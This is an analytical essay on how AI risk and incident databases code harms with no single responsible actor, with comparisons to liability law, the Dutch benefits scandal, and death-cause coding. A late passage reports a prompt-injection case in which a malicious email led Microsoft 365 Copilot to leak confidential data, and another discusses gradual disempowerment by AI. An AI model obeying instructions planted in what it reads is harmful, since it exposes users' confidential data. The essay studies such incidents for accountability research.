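Other proposals rely on insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced systems should carry insurance and face strict liability. He also proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Stanciuc reports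 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more recently suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Insurance ensures that the liable party can pay but does not identify that party, so all these plans still need a known operator or developer.

Insurers also need to predict losses. They can do this for car crashes because crashes are frequent and mostly independent of each other, but a fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Late in 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A government could act as insurer of last resort, as some do for nuclear accidents, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk that companies create.

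### Objections and replies

Critics of strict liability worry that it will keep useful products off the market. Suppose triage software saves 100 patients a year whom human dispatchers would have missed, but misses 10 whom the dispatchers would have saved. If the developer must compensate 10 families and earns little from the 100 rescues, it may withdraw the software, and 90 more people would then die each year.

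Supporters answer that the developer can charge ambulance services for the benefit and include the cost of compensation in the price. If the law refuses to compensate the 10 families, they bear the losses from a service that helps everyone else. Passing on the cost works only if the buyers can afford the higher price, and a public ambulance service with a fixed budget may not be able to. The EU's rules reduce the problem in a different way, because they do not treat a product as defective if it is as safe as people can expect.

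One objection to funds is that if every developer pays the same levy per emergency call, a developer that halves its error rate saves nothing. A fund can respond by charging more to companies with worse records, or by suing careless ones after it has paid the victims. But it then has to work out whose software caused which injury, which it was meant to avoid. When no actor is responsible for a harm, the fund has no company's record to base the levy on, so the levy can only discourage the activity as a whole.

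Market-share liability can also make careful companies pay for careless ones. Suppose company A handles 80% of emergency calls and misranks 1% of them, while company B handles 20% and misranks 4%. Out of every 1,000 calls overall, each company misranks 8. Dividing damages by market share would charge A 80% of the damages instead of half, and A would gain little by becoming more careful. This problem did not arise with DES because the pills were the same. AI models differ and change with every update, so a court would need error rates as well as sales figures.

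The California court in *Sindell* reasoned that companies that acted wrongly should bear a loss nobody can trace, rather than the person they may have injured. This reasoning is persuasive for DES and asbestos, where every defendant had allegedly acted wrongly. It gives no reason to hold the makers of navigation apps liable, since they took reasonable care and their apps saved customers time.

### Harms that remain out of reach

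These rules do not cover the traffic jam or the fall in young people's employment, even assuming AI caused the whole employment gap.

| Rule | What it still requires | The traffic jam | The missing entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | A defective product and a covered kind of damage | No defect | Lost income alone is not covered |
| Disparate impact | A specific practice that disadvantages a protected group | No protected group | No shared practice, and US federal age law starts at 40 |
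| Market-share liability | A wrongful product sold by several companies | No wrongful product | No wrongful product |
| Increased risk | A breach of duty by each defendant | No breach | No breach |
| Compensation fund | An injury that the fund covers | Possible, if it covers every fatal delay | Possible, if it covers unemployment in general |

Changing the age limit would not solve the employment case. EU law already protects workers of any age from discrimination, and a 23-year-old in Germany could challenge an employer's biased screening program. But most of the American gap came from reduced hiring. An employer that never advertises a post has no applicants to treat unfairly, and it has no duty to hire anyone.

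Some of the warnings most often coded "Other" on both entity and intent are even harder to cover with liability rules. If people gradually lose a shared picture of reality, or hand so many decisions to software that they feel powerless, no particular person has a loss that a court or fund could value. A reader might sue over a false statement about himself, but he could not sue over his neighbours no longer believing the same news.

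A fund could help in the other two cases, but only if it paid without requiring proof of what caused the harm. It could pay the family of everyone who dies waiting for an ambulance, or support every graduate who can't find work, whether or not AI was involved. Many countries already support unemployed graduates through unemployment benefits. The money reaches people whom no court would compensate, but the claim forms do not record why a job was never advertised.

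## What the residual records show about actor-and-intent frameworks

About a fifth of the coded risks in the MIT repository have the entity code "Other", and there are several possible explanations. The source documents may be vague. The harms may come from incentives that would lead almost anyone to act the same way. So many people may have contributed, or a machine may be so hard to predict, that nobody can fairly be blamed. Or many people may be responsible, but the entity field has no way to record them.

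The explanations lead to different remedies. Better reporting would fix vague documents, for example, but it would not slow down a race between companies.

### Vague documents

Every harm has causes, but brief descriptions often omit them, and coders who are not allowed to guess enter "Other". If missing information were the only reason for this, coders would use "Other" even in topics where someone must have acted, and they would rarely use it once they had fuller sources.

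The code appears in such topics, including fraud, but more detailed sources seem to reduce its use only slightly. CSET's annotators had whole news articles and still found the intent unclear in 24% of incidents, compared with about 30% in the MIT repository. The MIT tracker's figures were much lower, but they came from a language model that may have assigned codes without enough evidence. Vagueness also doesn't easily explain why double residuals are common among risks about loss of human agency and absent among those about false information, though researchers may write much more vaguely about the first topic.

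For many risk records, there is also nothing to investigate, because the harm has not happened. Where there is an event, investigation can replace one definite code with another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how this happened after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. (Hoffmann and Frase, describing the same crash, put more weight on the software's late recognition of the danger.)

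A coder who read only the first articles would have entered "AI". After the investigation, "Human" would be reasonable, and so would "Other", because the software and the engineers both contributed. Better information would have improved the record but would not have shrunk the residual category.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash to argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is incomplete. People who think about accidents look for an engineer who should have been more careful, while people who think about misuse look for a malicious user. In both cases, they expect that changing one person's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely.

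Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one person did. If one company refuses to release a product early, a rival may release one instead. Such risk is structural because it comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than to identify what set the snow moving.

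One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which may have turned a crisis into a war that few leaders wanted. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains did not malfunction and nobody misused them.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. A country deters attack by keeping some missiles or submarines that an enemy can't find. If AI made them easier to track, a government might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. The war might involve no AI weapons, and a coder would probably enter "Human" and "Intentional" even though AI had increased the danger.

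"Other" is not a reliable marker of structural risk. If it were, it would be common wherever incentives matter most. It is common in the records on loss of human agency, but only 1 of the 19 records on races between companies or states is a double residual.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument can explain the low figure. They point out that people tend to look only at the last step before a harm, which in a race is a company's decision to release something too early. But if their argument fits both a high residual share in one topic and a low share in another, neither figure tests it well. The records show that "Other" is a poor marker of structural risk, but they don't show how common such risk is.

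The label also affects how people think about blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" can still suggest that someone was at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That inference is risky because, as in the Uber case, engineers can be under real pressure and still choose to switch off the brake.

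### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most ambitious structural argument, that step-by-step progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe without a hostile system or a single breakthrough.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures depend on people. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. As AI takes over more work, that dependence weakens. An organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that do not. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that earn their money from AI can spend some of it on influencing laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to steer the institutions they live under, even though nobody decided to take that power away.

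*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) codes one risk of this kind, gradual loss of control, in a scheme with more fields than MIT's. It lists the intent as "Unintentional" and the entity as "Variable", with several agents involved. In the pathway it describes, widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work, until people cannot afford basic necessities. In MIT's terms, the entity would be "Other" but the intent would still be "Unintentional", so a count of records coded "Other" on both would miss one of the best-known examples of a harm that nobody chooses.

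The match with the repository's records is also loose. Twelve of the risks about loss of human agency are double residuals, but that subdomain also covers individuals who hand important decisions to AI systems, so someone would have to read all 12 to find out how many describe a society-wide loss of control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of disempowerment by AI assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment led voters to support strict limits on automation, for example, the process might stop early. The fall in young Americans' employment could be an early sign of disempowerment or an adjustment that ends within a few years.

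### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related problem in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that many officials contribute to a decision in many different ways, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. One is to hold the person at the top responsible, even if that person neither knew about the decision nor could have changed it. The other is to hold the whole group responsible, even though some members may have objected. He prefers to judge each official by whether their actions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. This takes longer when many officials are involved, but Thompson doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible.

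In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, return to the four barriers to accountability that she identified. One is many hands, and another is bugs, when developers treat software errors as unavoidable and so nobody's fault. A third is the computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor. The last is ownership without liability, when a company owns its software but does not have to answer for the harm the software causes.

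Few of these problems would be coded "Other". Forty civil servants who each contributed to a bad decision would still be coded "Human". If a company blames a bug or a computer, and a journalist repeats the explanation, the entity is coded "AI". Only a mixture of human and AI contributions regularly produces "Other", so someone looking for cases of many hands would have to search the whole database.

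### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes a different argument, which applies even if only one company and one user are involved. It rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between actions.

The principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining in the instruction manual how the machine will behave. In Matthias's example, the owner of a candle used in the normal way is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

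A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias concludes that neither can justly be held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He adds that some mistakes are unavoidable if a system learns by trial and error while people are using it.

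The argument is less convincing when the number of errors is predictable. Nobody can say which emergency call a triage model will rank too low, but its developer can test it and estimate that it will miss one heart attack in a thousand. The developer then decides whether to sell it, and the ambulance service decides whether to have someone check its rankings. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning of its dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular delay.

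He also accepts that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Compensation funds would share the cost of AI injuries in the same way.

Most of his cases would fall outside the databases' residual categories. A coder would enter "AI" and "Unintentional" for the lift, as the MIT tracker's model did for many ordinary software failures. If responsibility gaps exist, they are mostly among the 71% of tracked incidents with the entity code "AI", mixed in with cases where a company ignored an obvious defect.

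### Critics of the gap

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps and treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. Königs (2022) holds that anyone who worries about these gaps must show both that AI creates them and that they are bad. On this view, a gap might occur without giving much reason for concern.

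In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI harms have too many responsible people rather than too few. He distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. In his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

In Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution hits and kills a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and drive on. The parents can expect him to explain what happened and show that he was careful. Strict liability in law doesn't require fault either, but it leads to punishment or compensation, while Kiener's driver owes an explanation, an acknowledgement and perhaps an apology.

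If the lorry drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position, including the engineers who wrote the control software, the team that tested it, the staff who checked it against regulations, the designers of the warning display and the person in the cab. For Kiener, the practical difficulty is how to deal with so many people. If a family can demand answers from fifty people, each of them may refer the family to someone else.

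This account works well for mixed actors. In the triage version of the ambulance story, the developer and the dispatcher both helped cause the death and both had a duty to prevent such deaths, so both owe the daughter an answer. If Kiener is right, many of the "Other" records should involve several responsible parties who are easy to name, though nobody has published a count of such records.

The account is less helpful for the traffic jam, where it is unclear whether one driver among 900 caused the delay and whether a navigation company must guard against congestion from its rivals' users. It hardly helps with the missing entry-level jobs, since an employer has no obligation to fill a post it doesn't need. There can be many responsible people in most AI cases and still not enough in a few.

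The critics' position also matters for how people use the records, because a chart could easily present "Other" as "no responsible actor". That label would benefit a company or ministry that had made a series of bad choices. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials and ministers pointed to the spread of responsibility, and a committee of MPs then worked out who had decided what.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

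The committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. Its findings are in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

Since 2005 the Netherlands has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays the money and can reclaim it, while the social affairs ministry sets the conditions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws and is also the highest court in such disputes, recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the tax authority had to apply the rules mechanically because it had so many payments to make. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

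The law did not require officials to reclaim the whole allowance when a parent made a mistake. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the tax authority that it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, though he thought the strictest option was legally defensible. The authority chose the strictest option. A parent who had not paid all of her own contribution could lose the whole year's allowance, even though she had already spent it on childcare. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and still owed her childminder €500 might have to repay all of it. The authority later treated administrative errors, such as a missing signature, in the same way, and the Council of State's judges accepted this until October 2019.

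The approach became harsher in 2013, after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back each year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. A self-learning model selected suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The model used several dozen indicators, one of which drew on applicants' nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

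A new team also investigated childcare organisations for fraud. When the authority suspected an organisation, it stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used it, before examining their individual cases. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not, but had no data to support those figures.

Parents whom officials judged guilty of malice or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay within 24 months, which meant about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. If they could not pay, the authority could seize their cars or force them to sell their homes. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans on these grounds, often because a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

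Victims warned the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in letters in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 senior tax officials noted that they should tell politicians about the innocent 20%, but the item eventually disappeared from their list. A March 2017 memo argued for compensation, but nobody passed it on to Eric Wiebes, the state secretary (a junior minister) in charge. That August, the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the treatment of 232 families. Within weeks, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

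The government treated those families as an isolated case until 2019, when it became clear that the authority had used similar methods elsewhere. It ended the all-or-nothing rule that December. The whole cabinet had resigned by the time MPs debated the report on 19 January 2021, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) records. (Tweede Kamer is the House's Dutch name.)

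| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and parliament, 2004–05 | Passed the law without a hardship clause | The Council of State had recommended one |
| Tax authority, from 2009 | Reclaimed whole years of allowance | Its lawyer had described milder options |
| Council of State's judges, until 2019 | Accepted the all-or-nothing rule | Individual cases came before them |
| State secretary Frans Weekers, 2013 | Approved tougher action on fraud | Honest parents might wait longer for money; he denied knowing about the mass stops |
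| Senior tax officials, from 2013 | Allowed group-wide stops | Innocent parents could be affected |
| State secretary Menno Snel, 2019 | Let debt collection continue until November | Other groups of parents had debts too |

Unlike the choices in the traffic jam, some of these decisions would have made a large difference if reversed. A hardship clause would have let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. Under a milder rule in 2009, the parent in the example would have owed €500. The explanations the committee heard included the division of responsibility between ministries, and it said that such explanations "can never be used as an excuse".

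The inquiry showed that the tax authority chose the strict rule, but noted in a footnote that its source document does not make clear exactly who took the decision. Its remit excluded junior officials, blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles. MPs began the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen* (2024), their questions to a later inquiry, by asking whether officials had used nationality knowingly or even on purpose. That inquiry, in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), traced much of the misery to wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and changing the law.

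The scandal is a difficult case for the view that investigation moves cases out of the residual category. A coder who had only an early article about a discriminatory algorithm might enter "AI" and "Unintentional". The inquiry supports "Human" as the main entity, since people wrote the rules, stopped the payments and refused the repayment plans. But its findings make the intent harder to code. Senior officials expected some innocent parents to suffer, while several ministers said they had not expected this. If MIT's coders gave the whole scandal one record, these findings could reasonably lead them to change its intent from "Unintentional" to "Other".

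### Two errors in the residual share

The share of records coded "Other" is a poor estimate of how many AI harms have no responsible actor. It includes records whose source doesn't name the actor, along with those where a human and an AI both acted. It also leaves out harms that nobody's decision explains but that a coder assigned to whichever actor the document mentioned, as can happen with warnings about lost jobs.

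The two errors work in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Let *p* be the share of records that describe harms with no responsible actor. Coders label a share *a* of those records "Other", and a share *b* of the rest. The residual share is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. Very different values of *p*, *a* and *b* can produce the repository's 21%, as these invented examples show.

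| No responsible actor (*p*) | "Other" among these (*a*) | "Other" among the rest (*b*) | Residual share | "Other" records that have no responsible actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% | 5% |
| 36% | 50% | 5% | 21% | 85% |

A residual share of 21% could therefore occur whether actorless harms make up none of the records or more than a third of them. In the example where they make up 20%, coders nearly always find a convenient actor for an actorless harm, so they use "Other" less often for these harms than for ordinary ones. If actorless harms rose to 30% of the records, the residual share would fall to 19%.

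Estimating *p* from the residual share requires estimates of *a* and *b*. Rereading the "Other" records would show how many of them really have no actor, but researchers would also need to reread a sample of the "Human" and "AI" records to find the diffuse harms coded there. Removing "Other" from the list, as RiskNet's designers apparently did, brings the residual share to zero without changing the number of actorless harms.

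### Cause, blame and prevention

Part of the disagreement comes from using one pair of codes to answer several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with causality, blameworthiness, liability and the duties of a role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* divides the responsibility gap into several, including gaps in culpability, in accountability and in people's active duty to prevent harm. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and splits it in two, one about knowledge and one about control.

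For a database, it helps to ask separately who caused a harm, who is to blame and who could prevent the next one.

| Case | Who caused it? | Who is to blame? | Who could prevent the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | The driver | Nobody | Perhaps road designers |
| Uber crash | The software and the engineers who switched off the brake | Arguably the engineers and their managers | The company and its regulators |
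| Dutch scandal | Legislators, officials, ministers and judges | Many of the same people, to different degrees | Parliament, the tax authority and the courts |
| Traffic jam | Three apps and 900 drivers together | Nobody | The town council, or the app companies jointly |
| Missing entry-level jobs, if AI caused them | Thousands of employers, with AI companies and senior staff | Nobody obvious | Governments, perhaps by subsidising first jobs |

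The entity field mainly records what caused the harm. Intent is relevant to blame but doesn't determine it, since the Uber engineers did not intend a death, and neither does a careful driver who causes one. Neither field covers prevention, so an analyst looking for where a new rule would help could learn as little from a record coded "Human" and "Unintentional" as from one with residual codes in both fields.

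The people who could prevent a harm are sometimes not the ones who caused it. In the Tweede Kamer debate on the benefits scandal, Klaas Dijkhoff, speaking for the prime minister's party, said that an MP wants to know who did this and why it happened. Another speaker objected to the suggestion that one man was behind everything, because replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem. Parliament, for example, could have added the hardship clause at any time after 2005, whichever officials were running the tax authority.

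In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) returned to the problem of many hands and focused more on the people who design and oversee an organisation. Even if nobody can say which official caused a failure, someone may still have had the job of making sure warnings reached the minister. In the Dutch case, such people would include whoever kept the list from which the innocent 20% disappeared.

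Where no organisation is in charge, prevention depends on agreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think structural risks often require many parties to change their behaviour together. The parties would need to define the problem in the same way, agree on limits, find a way to check compliance and be willing to punish violators. This is hardest between states, which have no government above them, but states have done it before. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no single spray can or refrigerator had caused the damage.

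## Coding schemes that separate unknown, mixed and absent actors

A coder who enters "Other" has read the source and often knows whether it left out the actor, described several or ruled out any actor. The coder can't record which, because the field has no separate values for these cases. Doctors, statisticians and security analysts had the same problem long before anyone coded AI incidents, and the results of their solutions are documented.

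### Deaths of undetermined intent

Countries use the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to code illnesses and causes of death. Its latest revision, ICD-11, has two kinds of residual category. Coders choose "unspecified" when the source lacks the information they need, and "other" when the source is specific but the list has no category for what it describes. The newspaper item that blamed "a problem with the dispatch system" for the ambulance's delay would be "unspecified". If the item had reported that a storm knocked out the dispatch centre, the cause would be "other", because the coder would know what it was.

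The previous revision, ICD-10, also has codes for deaths from injury and poisoning where the intent is doubtful. The NHS's *Chapter XX External causes of morbidity and mortality* reserves them for events where the authorities have too little information to tell an accident from self-harm or assault. Doubt about intent is separate from doubt about what happened. The drug in a fatal painkiller overdose may be known when the intent is not, and a death may be clearly accidental even though its mechanism is unspecified. Code Y34, the ICD's version of a double residual, covers deaths where the intent is undetermined and the mechanism is unspecified.

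*A method for reclassifying cause of death* (Andreev, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2015) estimates how many Russian accidents, suicides and homicides were recorded as deaths of undetermined intent. Russia recorded 521,000 such deaths from 2000 to 2011, or 15% of its deaths from external causes, compared with about 12% in the United Kingdom and 3% in the United States. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 2.4 million Russian deaths of known intent, using ten details such as age, type of injury and place of death. They then used it to estimate the probability that each undetermined death was an accident, a suicide or a homicide. In about two-thirds of cases, one of the three had a probability of at least 75%. After a further adjustment for the rest, the researchers estimated that homicides in 2011 were about 82% above the official figure, and accidents and suicides about 24% above theirs.

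When a record gave the dead person's age as unknown, the model treated "unknown" as a separate value because it helped to predict the cause. AI databases could record whether a company declined to comment and test whether that is also informative.

Officials sometimes use the undetermined category deliberately to keep a suicide or homicide out of the statistics, and a model fitted to openly recorded deaths may misjudge the concealed ones. The category's meaning also varies between countries. British statisticians traditionally add undetermined deaths to the suicide figures because most of them are suicides, according to *Identifying Probable Suicide Clusters in Wales Using National Mortality Data*. Estimates by Andreev and colleagues imply that only about one in six undetermined deaths in Russia were suicides. *Accidents and undetermined deaths* reports that Norway coded no deaths as undetermined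 in 2008. This probably reflects Norwegian coding practice more than unusually clear deaths. Counts under a separate code for doubt are therefore comparable between databases only if their coders share a rule for when to use it.

### Moving deaths to likelier causes

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how many people die of each cause worldwide. Its researchers call uninformative cause-of-death codes "garbage codes" and reassign the deaths to plausible causes. Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Public health utility of cause of death data*.

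Researchers studying cause-of-death data first grade each code by how much it leaves open. Sepsis can follow from an infection, a chronic disease or a car crash, so it belongs to the least specific of four classes. "Unspecified stroke" leaves only three types of stroke possible, so it belongs to the most specific. The two vaguest classes accounted for 16.9% of registered deaths in the study's data, and in 2015 the share ranged from 3.7% in one place to 67.3% in another. An AI database could grade unstated actors in the same way, with "either the operator or the speech-recognition software" graded as much more specific than "a technical problem".

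The researchers then choose a method of reassignment. For about 32% of the affected deaths, they use certificates that list the whole chain of events, which show how often sepsis, for example, accompanies each underlying disease. For another 28%, they look at what happens as coding improves. If unspecified strokes become rarer while one specific type becomes more common, many of the unspecified strokes were probably of that type. For about 40%, they simply follow the known deaths. If a region has 60 deaths from one cause, 30 from another and 9 that could be either, the method adds 6 to the first and 3 to the second. (A fourth method covers fewer than 1%.)

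The effect on the rankings is large. In the US figures for 2015, opioid use disorders rose from 141st to 16th among causes of death, and in Brazil ischaemic stroke rose from 31st to 2nd. However, these comparisons also include some corrections for misdiagnosis.

But the results depend on the method. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* describes an earlier model that assigned all heart failure deaths among men over 50 in developed countries to ischaemic heart disease, whereas its own model reassigned only 25%. The method that follows the known deaths assumes that doctors are equally likely to miscode every cause. The chain-of-events method uses the study's own earlier estimates, so an overestimate in one round can carry over into the next. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* also found that outsiders have difficulty repeating the procedure on their own data.

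The study's assumption that every death has an underlying cause on its list is a more basic obstacle to using this approach for AI harms. The study treats "senility" as an impossible cause and reassigns those deaths to other causes. If the MIT team divided its "Other" records between "Human" and "AI" in the same way, it would wrongly attribute the traffic jam to one or the other. Reassignment makes sense only for records with an unstated actor, and only after coders have separated them from the rest.

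### Several actors in one security breach

Security analysts often use VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which the telecommunications company Verizon developed for recording breaches. One record can list several actors, each classed as external to the victim organisation, internal to it, or a business partner. If analysts cannot tell who was involved, they enter "unknown". The motive field has separate values for "unknown", "other" and "not applicable". Analysts can use "not applicable" when, for example, an employee emailed a file to the wrong person. They can also rate their confidence in the record.

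Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2023 found external actors in 83% of breaches and internal actors in 19%. The shares exceed 100% because some breaches involved both, as when an outsider bribed an employee. A coder using the MIT entity field would have to choose "Other" for a comparable mixture of a human and an AI.

Verizon counts "other" as a known answer when calculating percentages but excludes "unknown", on the grounds that nobody has measured those cases. This avoids presenting missing information as a finding, but readers may assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. If insiders are better at hiding their involvement, 19% is too low. VERIS has a category for environmental events such as floods and power failures, but none for harms that many ordinary decisions cause together.

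### Classifying AI risks by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies societal harms from AI with a series of yes-or-no questions, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every possible failure. It lists harm with no identifiable actor first.

| Question about the AI's creators | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
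| Did they expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge, because the other types all refer to the creators' intentions and so would miss cases where no single group had an intention. They criticise Yampolskiy's grid, from which the MIT taxonomy descends, for assuming that an AI system's creators share one intention.

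One of Critch and Russell's fictional examples begins with a free program that predicts people's behaviour from public information. Employers use it to avoid hiring people who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders lose work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the program learns from the arrests. No employer or police force could stop the cycle alone. MIT's coders might enter "Human", "AI" or "Other" for this story, depending on its wording, but it is clearly Type 1 in Critch and Russell's scheme.

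Types 2 to 4 also make distinctions that the MIT intent field lacks. Managers who cut a night shift knowing that some callers will wait longer come close to wilful indifference, whether or not a coder would call the delay intentional.

The questions are hard to use on news reports, though, because they don't allow "don't know" as an answer. Although the tree covers every logical case, a coder with a vague article cannot get past the first question. The questions are also about the people who created the technology. The man who cloned the dispatcher's voice may have used an ordinary program whose makers intended no harm, so even a version of his attack large enough to affect society would not fit easily under criminal weaponisation. Critch and Russell use the 2010 flash crash as an example of Type 1, although a trader later pleaded guilty to spoofing. If investigators had found that his orders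 caused the crash, its type would have to change.

A coder who concludes that no actor is decisive could use a reason code to record why. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails. One is the dilution of responsibility across teams and levels of an organisation, which can also extend along a supply chain or through AI agents that create further agents. Some of the nine conditions would make useful codes, but others would not, such as shifting blame onto someone else, which requires an actor who did something.

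### More fields for the same risk

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six risks by intent, entity and five other dimensions, rather than adding actor categories. "Competency" records whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful. "Polarity" records whether the harm comes from one AI agent or from the interaction of several. "Linearity" records whether the harm follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascading failures. "Reach" records whether outsiders suffer, and "order" records whether the harm results from an earlier effect.

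The entity is "Variable" for four of the six risks: cyberattacks, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The other fields supply much of the missing information, whereas a reader would learn little more from the MIT scheme. For example, gradual loss of control is coded as "multi-agent" and "non-linear", while cyberattacks are coded as "single-agent" and "linear".

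The code "Variable" is less clear. Chin uses it where a dimension is not specifically relevant to a risk, which is different from not knowing the answer. The entity field also includes "combination of humans and AI", but Chin doesn't assign that value to any of the six risks. More fields also create more chances for inconsistency. For gradual loss of control, the description gives both competency and order as "Variable", while the summary table has "Competent" and "First-order". Two coders are likely to differ more than one person does within a single document.

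### Contributing factors and missing evidence

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the factors that contribute to an incident instead of looking for one cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think as people do. One incident can have factors of all three kinds.

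Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence an investigator would need to test each factor. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had not filtered out the malicious instructions, but not whether the model had treated them as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's reasoning logs might show which happened, though such logs do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

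A coder could enter this as "unknown: reasoning logs not public", so that a later investigator knows what to ask for. The logs may later be deleted, which would change the entry from "not yet known" to "no longer knowable". Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all.

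Public databases record much less detail than this. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found no basic field for causes in either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and proposed one that accepts several causes. But their list of causes for infrastructure failures has only four categories and no value for an unknown cause. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the reporting framework that the OECD proposed in 2025 records whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which would help with coding mixed actors.

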